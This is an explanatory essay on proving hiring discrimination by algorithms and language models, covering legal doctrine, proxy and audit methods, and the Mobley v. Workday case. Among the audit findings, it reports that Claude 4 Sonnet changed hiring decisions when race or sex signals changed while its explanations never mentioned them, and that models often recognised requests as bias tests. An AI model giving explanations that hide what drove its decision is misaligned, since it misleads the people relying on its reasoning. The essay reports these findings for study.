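The past cases can also be biased. At the extreme, a firm could deliberately hire the least productive minority applicants for a time and train a model on their records. More subtly, a manager who feels threatened by capable women might hire only the ones who interview badly. If interviews predict performance, a model trained on his hires will underrate women, and he may not know that anyone is building one. A builder could also sabotage the training, for example by hiding a penalty in the code. Outsiders can detect that by repeating the training with the same target, inputs and data and checking whether their model predicts much better.

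### Cut-offs and overrides

An employer with a sound model can still choose the passing score to exclude a group. Bartlett and colleagues describe a job that requires people to lift 40 pounds regularly. A test of whether applicants can lift 70 pounds once predicts this ability with 90% accuracy, but the capable applicants who fail it are mostly women. A 50-pound test is 85% accurate and has no disparate impact. An employer that wanted few women could pick the harder test and justify the choice by its accuracy.

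The Third Circuit rejected a similar argument in Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (1999). The authority required police applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which excluded many women, and conceded that officers never had to do this at work. It argued in effect that more fitness was always better. The court held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum that the job requires. The authority later won the case, after the courts accepted that applicants who missed the cut-off were much less likely to do the job well.

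Lanning was a disparate impact case. In a disparate treatment case, an employer may set an unnecessarily high cut-off unless it does so because of the effect on a protected group. The best evidence of that motive would be a record of the decision, such as a table of pass rates by sex at each possible cut-off and an email in which the employer chose the one that few women passed.

Employers have good reason to look at such tables, since they have to know about a disparity to avoid liability for it. Acting on the tables is riskier. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their racial disparity. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the white and Hispanic firefighters who sued. Bartlett and colleagues infer that an employer could not lawfully adjust a model's results by race if the model correctly identified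 who was qualified.

If staff can override the model, the regression becomes useful again. Suppose the passing score is 60, and 100 applicants from each group score 59. Recruiters let through 30 of the A applicants and 10 of the B applicants. A regression of the final decision on score and group would show a 20-percentage-point gap among these applicants. Each of the 90 rejected B applicants could point to 30 comparators, the A applicants who were let through with the same score. The recruiters may have had reasons that the model did not capture, such as an interview, and the employer would have to state them at step two. An auditor who tests only the model's scores will miss every override, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that outsiders can identify them all with proper records.

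### Whose intent counts

A model has no motive, so a disparate treatment claim depends on the motive of a person. The clearest case is a manager who adopts a model to keep out a group, even if its builder was honest. The claim is harder to prove when the manager was honest and the bias came from someone else.

If a biased employee built the model, the closest rule comes from Staub v. Proctor Hospital, which dealt with bias passed on by a supervisor. That rule would fit a data scientist who added the college penalty to keep out group B, except that she may not supervise anyone, and the Supreme Court left open whether the rule covers co-workers. An employer that had checked each input and justified it independently would be in a better position than one that simply installed her model.

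If an outside vendor built the model, the employer can say that it honestly believed the scores measured ability. This is a strong answer under the honest belief rule unless the employer knew about the bias or ignored obvious signs of it. A plaintiff might reply that the vendor was the employer's agent, since Title VII's definition of an employer includes its agents. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court let claims against a software vendor proceed on an agency theory, but those were disparate impact claims. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) describes vendor liability as uncertain.

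The hardest case is a model that learned from supervisors' biased ratings. The supervisors may have meant to harm the people they rated, but not applicants they would never meet, so Staub fits badly. An employer that later notices the disparity and keeps the model knows about it but does not necessarily intend it. In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent requires acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

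Kleinberg and colleagues would go further in one situation, where an algorithm that maximises sales ends up favouring white applicants because customers buy more from white salespeople. A manager who preferred white applicants for that reason would be committing disparate treatment, and they would treat the algorithm the same way, even if it never received anyone's race. Their argument is persuasive if the employer knows why its model favours white applicants. If nobody knows, the intent that the Supreme Court requires for disparate treatment is missing, and disparate impact describes the case better.

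### The Input Accountability Test

An auditor who controls for a proxy cannot detect it from a blind model's scores, so Bartlett and colleagues test the model's inputs instead. Their Input Accountability Test is based on disparate impact law, particularly Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977). In that case, a prison system required guards to meet minimum heights and weights, which it defended as signs of strength. The Supreme Court ruled against the prison system because it had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job required.

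The test first asks whether the target, here strength, is a legitimate requirement of the job. It then uses data on existing employees to split each input into a part that strength explains and a remainder:

height = a + b × strength + remainder

Finally, it checks whether the remainder differs between the groups:

remainder = c₀ + c₁ × woman

If c₁ is zero, the input's errors are the same on average for men and women. Otherwise, the input penalises one sex for something other than strength, and Bartlett and colleagues would remove it from the model.

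They illustrate this with six men and six women who apply to be guards. A height rule accepts all the men and none of the women. A muscle-mass test makes just as many mistakes but spreads them evenly:

| | Strong enough but rejected | Too weak but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Height rule | 2 women | 2 men |
| Muscle-mass test | 1 woman, 1 man | 1 woman, 1 man |

Muscle mass passes the test, unlike height, because an input can pass even if fewer women than men qualify, provided that the difference reflects strength. In a larger simulation of 800 employees, women were weaker than men on average. After accounting for strength, women were still about 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet a height cut-off of 5 feet 10 inches. The difference for a muscle-mass cut-off was about one point and not statistically significant.

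A blind model can fail this test, because the test does not use the model's scores. If graduates of the local college do the job as well as everyone else, job performance explains none of the "college" input. The remainder is then the whole input, and the input fails because it is closely tied to group B.

The test is somewhat lenient as Bartlett and colleagues set it up. If women are weaker on average, the first regression attributes to strength part of the height difference that sex causes, so less of that difference is left in the remainder. Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same problem in their university example, and their solution of including the group in the first regression also works here.

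The legal scholar Talia Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess doubt that regulators can police inputs. They argue that it is hard to say when to remove a correlated input, and that a machine-learning model may select different inputs each time it is trained on a new sample. Bartlett and colleagues reply that their test determines when to remove an input, and that an employer eventually has to deploy one model, whose inputs anyone with access can examine. The second reply is convincing for a model with twenty inputs, but a model with thousands can combine inputs that each pass the test into a proxy that would fail it. Bartlett and colleagues suggest testing combinations too, but leave the details unresolved.

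A biased target is a more serious problem. If the prison measures strength through managers' performance scores, and the managers underrate women, an input that repeats their bias can pass the test. Bartlett and colleagues would then check the target against another measure. In their simulation, the women's performance scores were almost nine points lower than their muscle mass predicted, which exposed the managers' bias. This works only if the employer has a second measure it can trust.

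Large samples cause the opposite error. In a simulation with two million employees, the muscle-mass test failed because of a chance difference of about a tenth of a percentage point. Bartlett and colleagues therefore also calculate how often a randomly chosen woman fares worse than a randomly chosen man. They found that this happened about 50% of the time, which indicated no real penalty.

Excluding every input that fails the test may make a model less accurate. Bartlett and colleagues accept this loss of accuracy and argue that courts have too, as when the court in Lanning rejected the idea that more is always better. The alternative is to keep the input and correct for it by adding the protected attribute to the model, but a model that scores men and women differently invites a disparate treatment claim.

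In a McDonnell Douglas case, a failed test is evidence at step three. It undermines the claim that the employer used height to measure strength, but it does not show that anyone wanted to exclude women, since the employer may never have checked. The evidence would be stronger if the employer had run the test, seen the result and kept the input without explanation.

### The coefficient-shift test

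Huang and Hooker examine another test for proxies, which the Colorado Division of Insurance included in a draft regulation in 2023. The auditor runs two regressions of the model's output, such as an insurance price. Both contain the suspect input and the legitimate factors, but only the second contains the protected attribute:

price = m + d × input + legitimate factors

price = m′ + d′ × input + k × A + legitimate factors

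The test compares d with d′. If the input was a proxy for the group, part of its effect should move to the group's coefficient, k, in the second regression. The test thus uses omitted-variable bias to detect proxies, with the protected attribute as the omitted variable. Huang and Hooker flag an input if the change from d to d′ is statistically significant and larger than 10% of d.

The size of the shift follows from an identity:

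d − d′ = k × g

where g measures how much the share of group A rises with each unit of the input, holding the legitimate factors constant. But k is the adjusted gap. If the model is blind and the auditor has controlled correctly for every input, k is zero, so the shift is zero for every input, including the college penalty that the builder added on purpose. The false gap in the experience example has the opposite effect. Adding the group to that regression moves the coefficient on years from 4.36 to 4.8, a shift of 10%, although experience is the model's only input and it treats both groups alike. The test can thus clear a deliberate proxy and cast suspicion on an innocent input.

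In practice, auditors rarely know all the inputs. Huang and Hooker controlled only for the state's insurance loss figures for each area and for whether the area was in Chicago, so some of the shifts they found could be due to the insurers' other rating factors. They acknowledge this and present their results as an illustration.

Their correction to the test's standard error is important in any case. The variance of a difference between two estimates is

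variance(d − d′) = variance(d) + variance(d′) − 2 × covariance(d, d′)

They say auditors usually treat the two regressions as independent and so drop the covariance term. But both regressions use the same prices, so the two estimates rise and fall together from sample to sample, and the difference between them varies much less than either. Including the covariance made the standard errors 92% smaller on average. All 34 insurers' shifts were significant under the corrected formula, compared with none under the usual one, and 16 exceeded the 10% threshold.

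The test is more informative if the auditor replaces the model's output with the actual outcome it predicts, because whether a borrower defaults is not a fixed function of the inputs. The Federal Trade Commission used this approach in 2007 to study whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race in predicting car insurance claims. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* gives an example in which a bank is not allowed to reject borrowers for being divorced, but finds that a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts together predict defaults perfectly. When a statistician adds marital status to the regression, both inputs lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced.

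Even with this result, the bank may lawfully use these inputs if it does not intend to exclude divorced people and can justify the disparate impact. The article proposes that lenders drop a proxy whenever this does not reduce accuracy, and choose the model with the least proxy power among equally accurate ones. A bank that refused an equally accurate replacement would have trouble explaining why, which would help a plaintiff prove pretext.

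### Is discrimination easier to prove against an algorithm?

Kleinberg and colleagues think discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person's decision. A manager may lie about her reasons or not know them, and nobody can rerun her decision with one fact changed. An outsider with access to a model can change an applicant's diploma and see whether the score changes, and can examine the target, the inputs and the training data. This depends on employers keeping those records and making them available, which they want the law to require. They warn that without such safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, retrain so quickly that the company may not keep the version that made a particular decision.

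Kim and Eisler are also optimistic, but about disparate impact law. They argue that it suits algorithms better than people because an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, gives reproducible results, and is "motivationally flat", meaning that it is a single process without a person's mixed motives. A scoring model is one identifiable practice, which the plaintiffs in Wal-Mart could not find behind thousands of managers' decisions. An employer that cannot explain its own model will struggle to prove that the model is necessary for the job. Plaintiffs can also propose concrete alternatives, such as removing an input, and measure the effect.

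Flatness helps a plaintiff much less when she has to prove intent, because the process has no motives. She has to look for intent in the people who chose the target and the inputs, so the case for easier proof is weaker for disparate treatment than for disparate impact.

Kim and Eisler say that a lack of information hinders plaintiffs more than gaps in the law do. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm rejected them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler want testers to send in fictitious applications, employers to report results by group, and regulators to have a right to the totals. These measures would expose disparities, but a plaintiff under McDonnell Douglas would also need the design records that Kleinberg and colleagues want employers to keep. Those records may matter more now, because the Justice Department has indicated that the federal government will stop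 pursuing disparate impact claims, according to a June 2026 legal opinion that Kim and Eisler cite.

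## What audits of automated decisions measure and have found

Auditors of automated decisions mostly use four designs. They compare selection rates between groups, run regressions on real decisions, submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute, or split a gap between groups into the causal paths that produced it. The designs are useful at different steps of a discrimination case.

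| Design | What it measures | Use under McDonnell Douglas | Use in a disparate impact case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of selection rates | Raw gap | Supporting evidence at step three | Step one |
| Regression on real decisions | Adjusted gap | Step three, mainly where people decide or override | Step two, if the controls are limited to factors that predict good work |
| Correspondence test on the model | Whether changing the signal changes the result | Step three, as evidence of cause | Step one, for the part of the disparity that the signal causes |
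| Causal decomposition | How much of a gap runs through qualifications and how much through proxies | Step three, as a guide to which inputs to question | Steps one and two |

### Selection rates, job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of selection rates, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor that screened the applicants with online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 current employees apart from random people in its database, then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

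Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below 80% and a statistically significant gap. After a correction for the number of tests, 10.6% of the positions still met both criteria. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with such a disparity, although pymetrics tried to remove disparities from every model it built.

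Overall recommendation rates can hide disparities when groups apply for different jobs. Suppose one job attracts 300 white and 100 Black applicants, and its model recommends 40% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black ones. Another job attracts 100 white and 300 Black applicants, and its model recommends 70% of each group. Overall, the models recommend 47.5% of white and 57.5% of Black applicants, so Black applicants seem to do better. At step one, a plaintiff must identify a particular practice, which here is the first job's model. In Wal-Mart, the Supreme Court worried about the opposite problem, that a few stores could make a gap look general.

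Disparities can also vary by stage of the process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows about 497,000 records from a public employment agency, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, through seven stages that include automated processing, staff discretion and employers' decisions. There too, aggregate outcomes hid disparities.

The raw gap also depends on the cut-off. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They had GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, rate the 801 applicants whose applications included both a résumé and a video interview on a scale from 1 to 5. If the district had advanced only applicants rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have advanced more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have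 advanced more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates would have been about equal. The sample was too small for precise estimates, but an employer's choice among these cut-offs would affect which group advanced more often.

### Regressions where people follow a model

A regression on real decisions is most useful at the stages where people still decide, but even there it can mislead if people rely on a biased model. Researchers at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Participants showed little racial bias when they chose without recommendations, but when the recommendations were biased, their choices mirrored that bias.

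Suppose recruiters see a model's recommendation before deciding on each applicant, and an auditor controls for that recommendation. If the recruiters always follow it, the adjusted racial gap in their decisions will be zero, even if the model marked down every Black applicant. The recommendation is then a tainted control, much like a biased supervisor's ratings. An auditor who controls for qualifications instead will see the gap, but cannot tell whether the model or the recruiters caused it without testing the model itself.

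### Changing only the name

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, changing the name and pronouns to fit. They replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, so that the college would not reveal race. They gave all the versions to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

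The models rated women higher than men, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants higher than white ones. The differences were modest, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. On GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow EEOC guidance. Gaebler and colleagues suggest in the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), that the cause is post-training, when developers try to correct a model's biases.

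Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a simpler question on a larger scale. They took 6,006 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models answered yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap:

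gap = (pairs with yes only for the white name − pairs with yes only for the Black name) / all pairs

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names, calculated as (953 − 443) / 24,024. This is larger than the 1.6-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found in their field experiment at large US companies. Every model released from 2024 onward had either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names.

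A test like this comes closer to answering the but-for question in Bostock than any study of human recruiters can. An auditor can give a model the same application under two names and see both outcomes, as in the 953 pairs, whereas a manager would notice the repeat. A rejected applicant with access to the employer's system could run the same test on her own application. If changing the name turned her rejection into an interview, she would have evidence about her own case, which group statistics seldom provide.

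She would still have to connect that result to someone's intent. The test also measures only the effect of what the name signals. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the applications, the raw gaps hardly changed, and a statistical model could still predict race and sex fairly accurately from the remaining text. If a system deletes names first, a correspondence test that varies them would correctly find no effect, but the system could still have a disparate impact.

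### Why audits of similar models disagree

Gaebler and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5 and got opposite results. An, Huang, Lin and Tai got a third result, described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They randomly assigned qualifications to about 361,000 fictitious résumés and had five models score them from 0 to 100. Random assignment rules out omitted-variable bias, because no group has systematically better qualifications. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If each race had equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates would score only 0.07 points lower than white candidates on average, which would hide most of the penalty for Black men.

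The three audits differ in several ways. Gao and colleagues date their version of GPT-3.5 to May 2023, while Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024. One team used real applications with interview transcripts, and the others used invented applications. The models were also asked for different outputs, either a yes or no, a score out of 100, or a summary followed by a rating. None of the studies can separate the effects of these differences.

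The direction of bias can also change with the task. Researchers at the University of Washington found that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time when ranking résumés, and female-associated names only 11% of the time. But when models rate job applicants, several audits have found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test across 70 professions in which nearly all of the 22 models favoured women. In mortgage lending, a study described in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* altered applicants' race in real loan data. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones.

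In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap in interview rates by race or sex when they gave models a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. When they kept the instruction but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Making the leading commercial models explain their reasoning first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

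The models' written reasoning is a problem for the second and third steps of McDonnell Douglas. In one condition, Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or sex signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. An employer that repeats such an explanation in court meets its burden of production, and its managers may sincerely believe it. The correspondence test would show that the explanation was incomplete, but not that anyone at the company meant to discriminate.

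Some newer audits find no significant gaps between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 invented profiles in each field and 40 pairs of first and last names. None of their 36 planned group comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other.

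To see what their method could detect, they planted known disparities in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but they could not reliably detect disparities of 0.05 or 0.10. Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by about 0.11 positions, at least as much as any effect of race or sex they measured. A small racial gap in a ranking could therefore come from the order of the names if an auditor did not vary that order.

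When shown four copies of one application under names of different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, they identified it as a test of bias 89% of the time. They also ranked copies equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference, but they do mean that comparing identical résumés side by side reveals very little. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by varying the quality of the applications and balancing the names across them.

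One of their side tests showed why that balance is essential. Under one reworded instruction, applications with Black names scored 0.42 points lower than those with white names on a five-point scale. But the schedule had accidentally given Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, against 3.39 for those given white names. The gap nearly disappeared when the names were compared on the same applications, so most of it was omitted-variable bias, which the experiment was designed to prevent.

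Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their null result is consistent with Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias with bare prompts. An employer that relies on a vendor's clean audit therefore needs to know whether the vendor tested the employer's own instructions, company description and cut-off.

### Splitting a gap into permitted and forbidden paths

Correspondence tests keep qualifications equal, but real applicants' qualifications differ between groups. To preserve those differences, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used census and survey data to generate the 60,884 résumés in *PopResume*, which cover five occupations. Education, experience, names and home states in the résumés vary with sex, race and age roughly as they do among American workers. Four language models and four models that read images of the résumés scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

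Yu and colleagues divide the contents of a résumé into qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and state). For sex, with E for the average over applicants, they define

total effect = E[score if a man] − E[score if a woman]

direct effect = E[score if a man, with the résumé contents of a woman] − E[score if a woman]

The rest of the total effect runs through the résumé's contents. To divide it, they switch the qualifications and the proxies from a woman's to a man's one at a time. The result depends on which they switch first, so they average the two orders. This gives

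total effect = direct effect + effect through proxies + effect through qualifications

For accountants scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures are

1.1 = 5.3 − 6.2 + 2.0

Men scored only about one point higher overall, but that gap combines much larger effects in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, protected attribute and résumé format. In six of them, direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have found nothing. In 53, qualifications and proxies both had significant effects. In another six, the disparity came from qualifications alone.

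Yu and colleagues found direct effects in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé did not state or show the applicant's sex or race, and concluded that the models had inferred it. But a model that sees only such a résumé can respond only to the résumé's contents, so with exact controls for those contents the direct effect would be zero. Yu and colleagues had sorted first names into broad categories, such as typical of men, typical of women or neutral, and states into four regions, so differences within those categories probably showed up as a direct effect. There is also little data on how men with names typical of women would score, because few men have such names.

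Adding the direct and proxy effects together is safer. For the accountants, the sum favours women by about one point, while qualifications favour men by two. The direct effect is more meaningful when résumés include photographs, because the image shows the applicant's apparent sex and race. Adding photographs noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues call the path through qualifications legally permissible and the path through proxies impermissible. But a qualification requirement can be unlawful, as Duke Power's diploma requirement was, and an employer may use a proxy innocently. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other auditors could classify the variables differently. The decomposition is therefore most useful for finding which inputs an employer should have to justify.

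### What an outside auditor lacks

Bommasani and colleagues could study real recommendations because pymetrics signed an agreement that gave them access until the end of 2025 and gave the company no right to edit or veto their findings. They had each applicant's game results, so they could also run applicants through models for jobs those applicants had never applied for. Few outside researchers get this much data, and each kind of missing data affects the estimate differently.

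An auditor who lacks some of the inputs a system uses cannot control for them, so the adjusted gap may be too large or too small. In a correspondence test, the missing inputs include the employer's instructions to the model. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that an auditor who tests a language model with a generic prompt could report no gap for a system that has a 10-point gap in use.

Race was missing for 60% of the pymetrics applicants. If those who withheld it fared differently from those who gave it, the raw gap could be too large or too small. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported data on race, so they coded it by hand from the interview videos to compare selection rates. Mistakes in such coding usually shrink the measured gap. If an auditor misclassifies one in five people in each of two equally large groups, and the mistakes are unrelated to the decision, a real gap of 10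 points will look like 6.

A small difference in scores matters only to applicants near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 80, a 0.3-point penalty harms only those who would otherwise have scored between 80 and 80.3. Using invented applicants, An and colleagues estimated that the penalty would lower Black men's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points at that cut-off. The effect would be almost zero for an employer whose applicants nearly all score above 90, and larger for one with many applicants near 80. Without data on the real applicants, an auditor can show that a name changes scores but not how many people lost interviews.

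The racial gap in OpenAI's models changed from 2.1 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Testing the current version can therefore miss discrimination by the version that rejected the plaintiff, or find discrimination that the earlier version did not show. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) recommends reassessing a hiring system after any change to its model, prompts or screening rules, because each can alter the behaviour that an earlier audit measured.

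### Showing that a less discriminatory model exists

These gaps hurt the plaintiff most at the third step of a disparate impact case, where she has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose. She may have neither the data nor the computing power to build one. A court may also accept the employer's claim that its model and training data are trade secrets.

Black and colleagues explain that alternatives often exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. They cite Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, where an independent monitor found alternatives that had less disparate impact and performed about as well, without exploring every stage of development. Black and colleagues caution that the reduction may be small, particularly if the original model makes few errors to redistribute.

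*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen et al., 2025) proposes a way for a plaintiff to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists without building it. It plots each model's prediction error against the difference in selection rates between groups. The first two steps of the case establish where the employer's model falls on this graph. The frontier is the lowest error that any model of the same size as the employer's could achieve at each level of disparity. If the employer's model lies above the frontier, another model could match its error with less disparity.

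Tracing the frontier directly would mean training many large models, which costs more than building one alternative. Cen and colleagues instead derived a formula that predicts an upper bound on the frontier from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to them, and extrapolates to the size of the employer's model. If the employer's model has a higher error than the bound at the same disparity, a better model should exist. If its error is lower, the test is inconclusive, because the true frontier may be lower still.

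The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the model and its full training set. The test data should already be available from the earlier steps, but the employer would have to provide the rest. This is a much smaller request than asking for the model itself, and a judge may be more willing to grant it.

Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data, where it held even when some of their assumptions were false. They measure fairness only by selection rates and performance only by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what happened. An employer could reply that it cares about something else, such as how long its staff stay.

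The statute is a further obstacle because it requires that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, and a point on a graph is not a model an employer could adopt. The method may be more useful earlier in a lawsuit, to persuade a judge that the employer should search for a better model or let the plaintiff's expert do so.

For language models, a plaintiff may sometimes be able to name a specific alternative. Karvonen and Marks identified the patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to race and sex, and set them to a neutral value while the model assessed applicants. The gaps between groups typically fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. An employer can do this only if it or its vendor can alter the model's internal calculations, and Karvonen and Marks tested it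 only on models that anyone can download.

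## Automated decisions before courts and regulators

No US court appears to have decided whether the reason given for an algorithm's decision was a pretext. In the hiring case that has gone furthest, Derek Mobley lost his intentional discrimination claim in 2024, before the software company he sued had to give any reason for its results. His disparate impact claims continue.

### Mobley v. Workday

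Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday's software, and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he said, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

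In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California. He claimed intentional discrimination based on race and age, and disparate impact based on race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to the law firm Proskauer, she pointed out that he had not said whether he disclosed his protected traits to Workday, had not described his qualifications for the jobs, and could not show a broad disparity from his own experience alone.

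In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Mobley's amended complaint. Workday argued that the statutes cover employers, not software vendors. She answered that they define an employer to include its agents, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. She concluded that nobody would be liable in that case unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

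In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday's screening tools were a specific practice, and that Mobley's hundred rejections across many industries made it plausible that the tools caused a disparity. She compared his record to one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants like him.

That comparison favors Mobley, because one person's rejections are weak evidence about a group. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that average chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be less than one in a thousand.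 If the chance was 2%, because the jobs were competitive or the applicant's experience did not fit, the probability would be about 13%. Rejections alone also cannot show whether race, age, disability or something else caused them. But at this stage Mobley needed only a plausible inference.

Mobley's intentional discrimination claim nearly met the elements of a prima facie case. Judge Lin accepted that he had adequately alleged his qualifications, and that the software could have inferred his race from his Morehouse degree and his age from his 1995 graduation, though he stated neither. But he alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. He argued that Workday knew about the tools' effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, an employer's awareness that a policy will harm a group is not intent. The Supreme Court had taken the same view in Feeney. Judge Lin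 dismissed the claim but said Mobley could ask to restore it if discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, revealed discriminatory intent.

### Workday's case since 2025

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over forty about the age claim so they could join it. Workday objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Judge Lin replied that everyone in the group shared one question, whether the recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over forty. She cited *Wal-Mart*, in which the Supreme Court said that a biased test given to every applicant would satisfy the common-question requirement.

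The standard for preliminary certification is low, close to the one for surviving a motion to dismiss, so the ruling is not evidence that the system discriminates. It only allowed notice and further discovery, after which Workday could ask the court to break up the group.

Three more plaintiffs later joined the suit, which now includes sex discrimination claims and claims under California's civil rights law. Much of 2026 went to procedure, according to Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In January Judge Lin said the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel". In March she let disparate impact claims proceed, and Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants, not just employees, can bring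 disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute.

In June she let the California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

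The dispute over evidence matters most for any future claim about intent. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on what Workday had to hand over, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report:

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, and the tests were for legal advice |
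| Its customers' applicant data | Refused | Workday has no right to obtain that data on demand |
| Workday's own workforce reports to federal agencies | Granted | Workday uses the same tools to hire, so the reports bear on what it knew about disparities |

The first ruling denies the plaintiffs the record most likely to show what Workday knew and how it responded. Workday had advertised its bias testing in a fact sheet, but Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. The second ruling sent the plaintiffs back to the employers, some of which had already told them to ask Workday. The third ruling helps the plaintiffs less than it seems to, because even if the reports prove that Workday knew about a disparity, that would not be enough to restore the intent claim.

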